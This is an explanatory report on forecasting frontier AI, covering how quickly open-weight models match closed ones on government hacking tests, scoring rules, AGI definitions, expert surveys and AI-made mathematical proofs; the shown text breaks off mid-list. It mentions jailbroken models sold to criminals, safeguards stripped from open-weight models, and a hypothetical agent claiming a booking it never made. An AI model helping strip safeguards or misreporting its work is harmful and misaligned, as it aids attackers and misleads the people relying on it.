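# How Fast Frontier AI Will Improve and Spread: Base Rates, Disagreement and Planning Under Uncertainty

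## What is being judged, and in what terms?

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and what will follow. Two questions matter to almost every government over the next few years: how much the most capable systems will improve, and how soon the same abilities will reach many more people, companies and states. Forecasters use trend lines, surveys of researchers, prediction markets and models of computing power, and their answers can differ by decades. Some of that gap is real disagreement about the world, but a surprising amount comes from people using the same words to answer different questions.

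The managers of a hospital network deciding how fast to replace its old software would like to know how long they have before today's best AI hacking ability is available to anyone. HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks*, written for hospital finance managers, describes incidents in the summer of 2026 at AnMed, a health system in South Carolina, and JPS Health in Texas. Both switched to downtime procedures and diverted patients.

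Answering that question requires three forecasts: what the best models will be able to do, who will have access to them, and who will use them against hospitals.

On capability, much of the public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated corporate networks built for practice attacks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have compromised the hardest of these ranges, as Martin reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). The ranges have no human defenders, so a hospital with a competent security team can't use that result to estimate its own risk. Any claim about how the next models will perform against human defenders is still a forecast.

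Access is a separate matter. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which anyone can download, had matched a model that Anthropic had released in June under tight restrictions. On one small simulated network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither completed the range that the OpenAI models had completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Martin, judges that today's closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027", which would close that remaining gap.

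The NCSC has also made a forecast about use. In November it said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China is probably the best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). A state with its own AI laboratories doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish a model, so the attack could come before the access date or long after it. It may also never come, if nobody able to attack decides to.

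People who know all this still fail to keep the three forecasts separate. In April 2026 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that openly available models would catch up at finding software bugs in "something like six months", after which every ransomware actor would be able to find and weaponise them. Strictly, "able" refers to access, though most readers will take it as a forecast of attacks. The access forecast has held up fairly well, since Moonshot published Kimi's weights about seven months later, although AISI's ranges test whole attacks, which is a somewhat different skill from finding bugs. The forecast of attacks is harder to judge. In September RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from a London defence think tank, described criminals as adopting AI rapidly,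 yet urged the government to act "before criminal use becomes routine". In June the American Hospital Association's John Riggi warned, in a statement carried by Periop Leader (2026), that frontier models would make a difference to cybersecurity "within months, not years", and a hospital manager could fairly have asked which of the three forecasts he meant.

### Access and adoption

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Mythos 5 represented the frontier in June 2026, but other models had surpassed it by December.

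An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these controls, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained in July 2026, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

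*Access* is an actor's ability to run or call a model with a given capability, and it comes in degrees. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* put the number of organisations approved to use the most cyber-capable American models at a few hundred. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces where other buyers can get custom models and "jailbroken" ones, whose safety rules someone has bypassed through prompting or fine-tuning. Even a model that is free to download costs money to run, though the amount may deter few people. AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack by Kimi.

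*Adoption* is the regular use of a capability in real work. It comes after access, sometimes long after. The researchers who spoke to Axios named three things that had kept criminals from taking up AI: restricted access, high costs, and little incentive to change tactics. All three are weakening, but publishing a model's weights mainly affects access. A gang whose present methods pay well has no particular reason to learn new ones as soon as a better model appears. The same is true of a hospital's security staff, even though they could use AI to find the hospital's weak points before anyone else does.

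In writing about AI, "diffusion" can mean either the spread of access or adoption. The US Commerce Department's "AI diffusion" rule, issued in January 2025, was about access: who could buy advanced chips and obtain the weights of closed models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses "diffusion" for the speed at which AI transforms the economy, which depends on adoption. From here on, this report uses "diffusion" only for adoption and "spread of access" for the other meaning.

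### A moving target or a fixed one

The hospital's question is about *today's* best hacking ability, so it concerns one fixed level of skill. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy aim. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one set level of capability, whoever has it, while a *frontier target* concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time.

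Export controls on advanced chips can serve a frontier target, because training a frontier model may take a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, and controls can plausibly reduce the number of players able to build one. Keeping everyone from AI that could help a novice hack the US power grid is a fixed-capability target. Toner thinks the same controls are useless for this, because the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly once somebody has reached it, and nobody can police eight chips in a basement. Toner would rather use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when such a capability is seen coming and when it becomes widely available, to strengthen defences.

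A claim about "frontier hacking" can be both true and false in the same week unless it gives a date for the frontier. In December 2026, open-weight models had caught up with Mythos 5 but were still behind GPT-6.2 Astra. For the hospital, the comparison with a fixed model is the one that matters, because its old software is just as vulnerable to Kimi whether or not a better model exists.

Legislators face the same choice. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, approves because a moving definition keeps exceptional rules aimed at a small number of exceptional models. This is a sensible way to target the frontier, but a model can drop out of the category as others overtake it, even if it remains just as capable of hacking into hospitals.

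### From past cases to a probability

For the hospital to put a number on access, the usual first step is to find a *base rate*, meaning how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are the *reference class*. The relevant quantity here is the *lag*, the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and the first open-weight model to match it. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies from December 2026, today's frontier will reach everyone between April and July 2027. But AISI had also tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and those trailed by six to ten months. Using those models as the reference class gives June to October 2027. Nearly all of the judgement goes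 into choosing the cases, because the rest is simple arithmetic.

Reasoning from a base rate is called taking the *outside view*, while the *inside view* starts from the particulars of the case. There was a reasonable argument for the inside view here, because the best closed models improved at hacking unusually fast in the spring and summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* observed that Mythos and another closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked like a break in the trend, which made it hard to know how long open-weight models would take to match them. AISI gave a similar warning about its own figures. Kimi then matched Mythos 5 after about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". This result supports the outside view, but it is only one case on one family of tests.

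A date alone is a poor forecast because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The *median* of a forecast is the value with half of the probability on either side. Someone whose median is June 2027 thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. A *probability interval* is a range with a stated chance of containing the answer. For example, an 80% interval from March 2027 to June 2028 leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it. AISI's "four to seven months" is the spread of a few measurements, four or five months on short tasks and just under seven on a cyber range. It isn't a probability interval because it has no stated chance of containing the next case, so it doesn't rule out a date later than July 2027.

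### Keeping score

Forecasts stated as probabilities have the great merit that someone can mark them afterwards. The *Brier score* does this for a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters were asked in the summer of 2026 whether an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges by the end of the year. One said 70% and the other 20%. It happened, so the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

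The square is there for a reason. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f. With probability p the score is (f − 1)², and otherwise it is f², so the average works out as

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster says, and it vanishes when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating their real belief. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so averages 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. The second term, p(1 − p), is luck that nobody can remove without learning more about the event.

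One score proves little, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Many forecasts together can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being insightful. For example, quoting the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Without calibration, though, the stated probabilities mean little. Checking it requires a stock of questions that have already resolved, and Sarma and colleagues find a severe shortage of these for long-range AI forecasts. Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI, because it hasn't arrived yet.

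### When the dates differ because the words do

Scoring also assumes that two forecasters have the same event in mind. With *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, they often don't. Sarma and colleagues (who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it) list eight definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores models as a percentage by comparing them with a well-educated adult across ten mental domains; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by a change as large as the Industrial Revolution rather than by comparison with people.

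These choices move dates by more than most evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For full automation of labour it was 2116. The two answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job. The forecast on the site Metaculus was earlier, at about 2033 as of early 2026, partly because the site needs criteria a judge can check, which tends to produce a narrower and easier target than the one survey respondents have in mind.

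Forecasters also differ in which stage they are trying to date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right. Access to a capability falls somewhere between the first two stages, and it may matter more than either to a hospital worried about hackers. In RAND wargames in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

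It helps to ask what would settle a disagreement. If two people disagree about whether an open-weight model will beat AISI's hardest range by July 2027, more tests can reduce their uncertainty in the meantime, and by that date they will know whose forecast was better. But no measurement will settle whether a system that does most office work but can't run a laboratory counts as AGI. They should each say what they mean by the term and forecast that. For instance, *strong AGI* has one demanding definition, which is AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and cheaper.

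Sarma and colleagues report that even when people use the same definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data, they often reach very different conclusions about timelines. These disputes are about how AI progress works. Evidence can help settle them, though perhaps not before governments have to decide.

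## What do people who follow frontier AI agree on?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed-door workshop on using AI to do AI research. Some of the guests looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

They had reason to expect otherwise. One of them, Thomas Larsen, had helped write *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade and may reach superintelligence. Another, Sayash Kapoor, had written *AI as Normal Technology* with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan. It predicts gradual growth like the growth that followed electricity and the internet. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) later set out eleven points on which both camps agree. Nicholas Carlini, an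 AI researcher who also attended the workshop, wrote the first draft.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's own report of the workshop, describes more disagreement. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards highly automated AI research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. This is compatible with the other account, because people can have similar expectations for 2027 and very different ones for 2035.

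### What the two camps predicted

The authors were much firmer on some points than on others. They expected *saturation* of benchmarks, which they compare to exams for AI systems, within a few years: models would match or beat human experts on most existing tests, and the tests would no longer distinguish between good models. In the magazine Asterisk, they wrote that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Scores have since risen a long way toward that level (the figures are under "How fast are capabilities growing?"). But the authors called this outcome only "possible", so hardly any result could prove them wrong.

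Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *AI 2027* about what it would mean for models to saturate benchmarks. They think a model could fix the software bugs in a benchmark better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but treats it as smaller.

All of them thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though for the *AI 2027* team this was a close call. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035, two to four years later than their medians in April of that year. Neither this prediction nor the shared prediction that AI will matter at least as much as the internet can be settled yet, and they all admitted that the second was hard to make precise.

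They also predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The prediction about science held for about six months.

### AI discovered new mathematics in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that a distance that occurs unusually often becomes the unit. This gives about

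n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number. Any δ above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* and got a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which one of them, Will Sawin, later raised to 0.014. The method starts from Erdős's grid, whose points behave like complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers. The model replaced these with number systems of higher and higher dimension, which contain far more numbers of size exactly 1, and then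 projected the points back onto the plane.

A general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics, found the argument without human help. But OpenAI's staff chose the problem, as part of a set of Erdős problems they were using to test models, and mathematicians checked and improved the proof. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who assessed the result, called it the first famous open problem that AI had solved with no human intervention after being given the question. The joint authors had thought AI probably wouldn't be able to do this by early 2029. They gave no probability, but if they meant an 80% chance that it wouldn't, this part of the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64.

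Gowers was nonetheless relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He suspects the list for this proof is short and begins with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction". His colleague Thomas Bloom explains that people still missed it because someone had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory well enough to finish the proof.

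Later results make it harder to explain the episode as luck in finding a counterexample. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. A lucky example could not have established this result, because it requires a general proof.

The invariant subspace result, in December, was another counterexample, on a question that specialists had been unable to answer for decades. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space keeps at least one direction in place, and mathematicians use this to break transformations into simpler pieces. The *invariant subspace problem* is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind that matters most in mathematical physics: whether every bounded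 linear operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper because of a gap in the argument.

The answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history of the proof, a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". An internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic posted it on 2 December. The model built its operator as a limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Nine days before finishing, it had read an OpenAI construction for an easier, related problem, which the paper credits. This doesn't make the discovery less independent, since human mathematicians also build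 on each other's work. The paper came with a computer-checked proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports an outside replay of that proof, which passed three separate checkers and whose formal statement matched the Hilbert-space problem.

Several other discoveries of 2026 are weaker tests of the forecast because people played a larger role in them. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes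 how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on cryptographic algorithms.

A defender of the forecast could reply that mathematics isn't science, because a proof needs no experiments and other people can check it line by line. Some evidence supports treating the two separately. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the agents' papers scored two and one out of six. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When reviewers criticised the design of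 the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Its main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one task. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the work, so one of the two camps was testing a question on which it had already taken a side. Even so, bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores. The forecast has failed for mathematics, but it could hold a while longer for open-ended experimental research.

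### Ordinary errands are harder to judge

The authors also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Their standard was a human travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to London by accident, or claim to have booked a flight without doing so.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits, though it's thin and some of it predates the current models. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. That is a good result for an assistant but a poor one for a system that is supposed to work alone. Chakra's *Introducing MAGI Benchmark* reports that frontier models completed fewer than 30%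 of its office tasks, which spanned an average of more than four applications, at the first attempt. Chakra designed the test and benefits if it looks hard, and newer models may well do better. The agents in the machine-learning study also failed at the simple task of keeping their papers within a strict length limit.

None of these tests measures reliability, meaning how often an agent fails badly over thousands of routine errands, and a handful of impressive demonstrations can't show whether an agent is reliable or unreliable. To be 95% confident that an agent fails on fewer than one booking in a thousand, an airline would need to see about 3,000 bookings in a row without a failure. An agent that failed on exactly one in a thousand would still have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

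The authors were right to expect high scores and silly mistakes at the same time, but they underestimated how advanced AI's best work would be. A government that took failures at booking flights as a sign that AI was years away from doing research would have made the same error.

### The shared policy proposals

The last six of the eleven points are about what to do. The authors agree that nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations, so developers and users should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical things such as data centres or nuclear weapons. Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during training and at the end of it. The authors also want stronger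 protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and enough government expertise to evaluate models and follow the industry. They think wider adoption of AI is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks.

People who follow frontier AI often support the same proposals for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other controls can provide much of the protection if alignment is imperfect, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both camps agree about present systems despite this dispute, so the proposals are useful to a government that can't tell which camp is right.

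The most specific proposal concerns an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI research, the better systems improve it further, and capabilities grow very fast. *AI 2027* predicts something like this, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect shortages of real-world data and other outside limits to prevent it. But both sides think rapid gains in secret would be dangerous, and they want information about capabilities and safety incidents to flow quickly out of the companies. Toner and colleagues also found broad agreement at the CSET workshop that such scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

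Companies keep some of this information to themselves, at least for a while. The unit distance and invariant subspace proofs both came from internal models, and the public learned of the second 18 days after the model found it. That delay is harmless in pure mathematics, but the same secrecy could hide a jump in the speed of AI research. Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release about automating their research, and that the early transparency laws do not focus on it. By July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called in a letter for the US government to be able to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank that analysed the letter.

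### Larger groups of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked them all to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and each higher level covers a longer span of history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average probabilities.

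| AI's impact by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 8, technology of the century | electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 7 or lower (the remainder) | credit cards, at level 7 | 30% | 34.5% |

Both groups therefore see about a two-in-three chance that AI will have at least as large an impact as electricity. Few of them seem to expect strong AGI before 2029. For a somewhat easier standard of AGI, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. The median year was 2050, assuming it happened at all.

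Averages like these can hide a lot of disagreement. A group average of 35% could mean that everyone says 35%, or that about a third of the group is certain and the rest rule it out. The panel's other figures suggest something in between. In spring 2026, 53% of the experts who had answered both surveys thought level 8 was the most likely outcome, up from 38% in summer 2025, but nearly half still chose another level. The average expert's expected level rose by only 0.2, from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than a full level.

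The survey closed on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so the ratings don't reflect that result or anything later. The members of the public LEAP surveyed expected less, with an average level of 7.25.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts summarised the evidence on general-purpose AI. Their advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full control of the content, so nominating an adviser didn't mean endorsing the findings. The main findings, according to a press release carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), are similar to the joint essay's. Capabilities were improving fast, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. Performance was "jagged", with failures at some seemingly simple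 tasks, and adoption was swift but uneven.

This agreement is about the state of AI up to about the end of 2025, which is easier to agree on than its state in 2029. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) also notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations, so their work can't count as support for the audits and disclosure rules that the two camps want.

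### How people can agree and still be wrong

The joint essay presents the shared views of half a dozen people from camps that argue in public. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among allies would be, because each side had a motive to find the other's mistakes. Yet they all expected AI to make discoveries later than it did.

One likely reason for shared mistakes is that people outside the companies read the same benchmark results and company announcements. They also work together. Toner and Steve Newman, two of the workshop's organisers, later joined Kapoor and Narayanan on the study of AI agents doing machine-learning research. Such collaboration improves studies, but it also means that the collaborators' opinions may not be very independent of each other.

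A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that every forecaster's error has the same variance σ², and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If forecasters' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging five forecasts cuts the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five cuts it to 0.6σ². In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both surveys. With the same correlation, their average would have a variance of just over 0.5σ², about the same as the average of two independent forecasters. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but with any sizeable correlation, a large panel is much less reassuring than the same number of independent forecasters would be.

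People inside the companies see evidence that outsiders don't, and some hold a more dramatic view. IFP reads the employees' letter of July 2026 as claiming that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research. Eight months earlier, the *AI 2027* team had said only that this was more likely than not within a decade. People who sign such letters are presumably more worried than their colleagues, and engineers can overrate what they are building. But if the signatories are right, the two camps' shared view of the near term is already out of date.

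## Which past cases give a base rate?

If experts can all make the same mistake, it helps to have a starting estimate that doesn't depend on their opinions about AI. Past cases can provide one, but someone has to decide which cases are relevant.

The usual method comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They argued that people neglect the outside view, which is based on how similar cases turned out. Instead, they said, people rely too heavily on the inside view, which is based on the details of the case at hand, even when their information about it is scanty and unreliable.

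Plans overrun partly because many things have to go right at once. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Suppose ten things could each go wrong independently, with a 5% chance each. The chance of at least one problem is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but a planner who considers them one at a time will find each unlikely. Estimating from how long similar projects took avoids this mistake, because their delays include the ones that nobody foresaw.

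Kahneman and Tversky didn't want experts to throw away what they know about the case. Their procedure has five steps: choose a reference class, estimate the spread of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case, judge how predictable such cases are, and move the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the editor's past predictions have correlated with actual sales at 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800.

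The same calculation applies to the hospital's question about open-weight models. Suppose the average lag in the reference class is 5.5 months, but an expert expects ten because the best closed models have improved quickly. If such experts' predictions correlate 0.4 with outcomes (a made-up figure), the corrected estimate is 7.3 months.

This procedure will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that limitation, and replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher, but it's less reassuring for a government, because failing to prepare for one exceptional AI system might do more harm than several false alarms.

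### One event, many classes

Even the novel belongs to several classes: books by the same author, books on the same topic, and hardcover novels in general. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that the *reference-class problem* arises because an event's probability can change with how we classify it. A broad class has plenty of data, but many of its members are nothing like the case at hand, and narrowing the class to closer matches leaves too few of them.

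A base rate is especially hard to find for AGI. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some forecasts had little or no relevant record to draw on, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. AGI looks more like that cure than like a new novel, which can be compared with earlier novels.

Forecasters can sometimes find a base rate by changing the quantity they forecast. The development costs of new products may have little in common, but their cost overruns, as a percentage of budget, are easier to compare. Similarly, forecasters can predict how long an open-weight model will take to match a closed one, instead of the date. There are no past cases of a model matching GPT-6.2 Astra, but there are several of an open-weight model catching up with a closed one.

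For AI progress as a whole, three classes of past cases get most of the attention: recent AI trends, sudden jumps in other technologies, and research goals that people pursued for a long time.

### Recent trends

The most natural reference class for next year's AI progress is the last several years of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Someone who extrapolates this trend treats next year as another member of the same class.

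These are the closest comparisons available, and they are well measured. But they all come from one boom, so we can learn little from them about how booms end. Using a trend in computing power to date AGI also requires an assumption about how much computing power AGI needs. An influential 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra used estimates from biology, including the computing power of the brain, and gave a median of about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that put newer trend data into such models gave central estimates of around 2030.

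### Sudden jumps

AI may depart from its trend altogether. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for cases where other technologies departed from their trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was improving by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

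AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. Some of these jumps rest on patchy old data. When AI Impacts kept only clear departures from a well-established trend, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) still had a jump of more than a century, and ten events accounted for all of those jumps. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth about 2,000 years of progress in sending short messages.

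One in three is the wrong base rate for such a jump in AI over the next few years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound. Many of the trends cover centuries. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising.

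Two of the case studies were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years' progress or more. One tracked the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other examined AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the present AI boom, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

This is weaker evidence against surprises than it seems. When a quantity grows fourfold a year, ten years of progress multiplies it by 4¹⁰, or about a million. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted a jump worth a single year, though it would matter a great deal to a hospital with old software.

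### Long-sought goals

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats AGI as a goal that a scientific field has pursued since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI research. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is slightly easier to achieve than strong AGI. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI yet.

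Each year of research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let p be the forecaster's probability, before any research, that the first year will succeed. It's convenient to treat p as if the forecaster had already seen one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, so that

p = 1/(b + 1), and therefore b = 1/p − 1

Each real year without AGI adds another failure. After k of them, the chance that the next year fails too is

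(b + k)/(b + k + 1)

Now suppose n years have failed. The chance that the next m years all fail is the product of these fractions from k = n to k = n + m − 1:

(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Every numerator except the first cancels with the denominator before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance that at least one of the m years succeeds is one minus this:

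chance of AGI within m years = m/(b + n + m)

Davidson's central choice for p was 1/300, so b is 299. If we count 2026 as a failure, there have been 70 failed years, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. When Davidson was writing, 64 years had failed and 16 remained, so the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches the figure in Davidson's report.

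An older rule, from the mathematician Laplace, uses the same formula with p = 1/2. It gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, but it would also have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Davidson rejected it because ambitious projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

Nearly everything therefore depends on p, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

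- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so Davidson's cautious estimate was 1/300, which means a 25% chance within a century.
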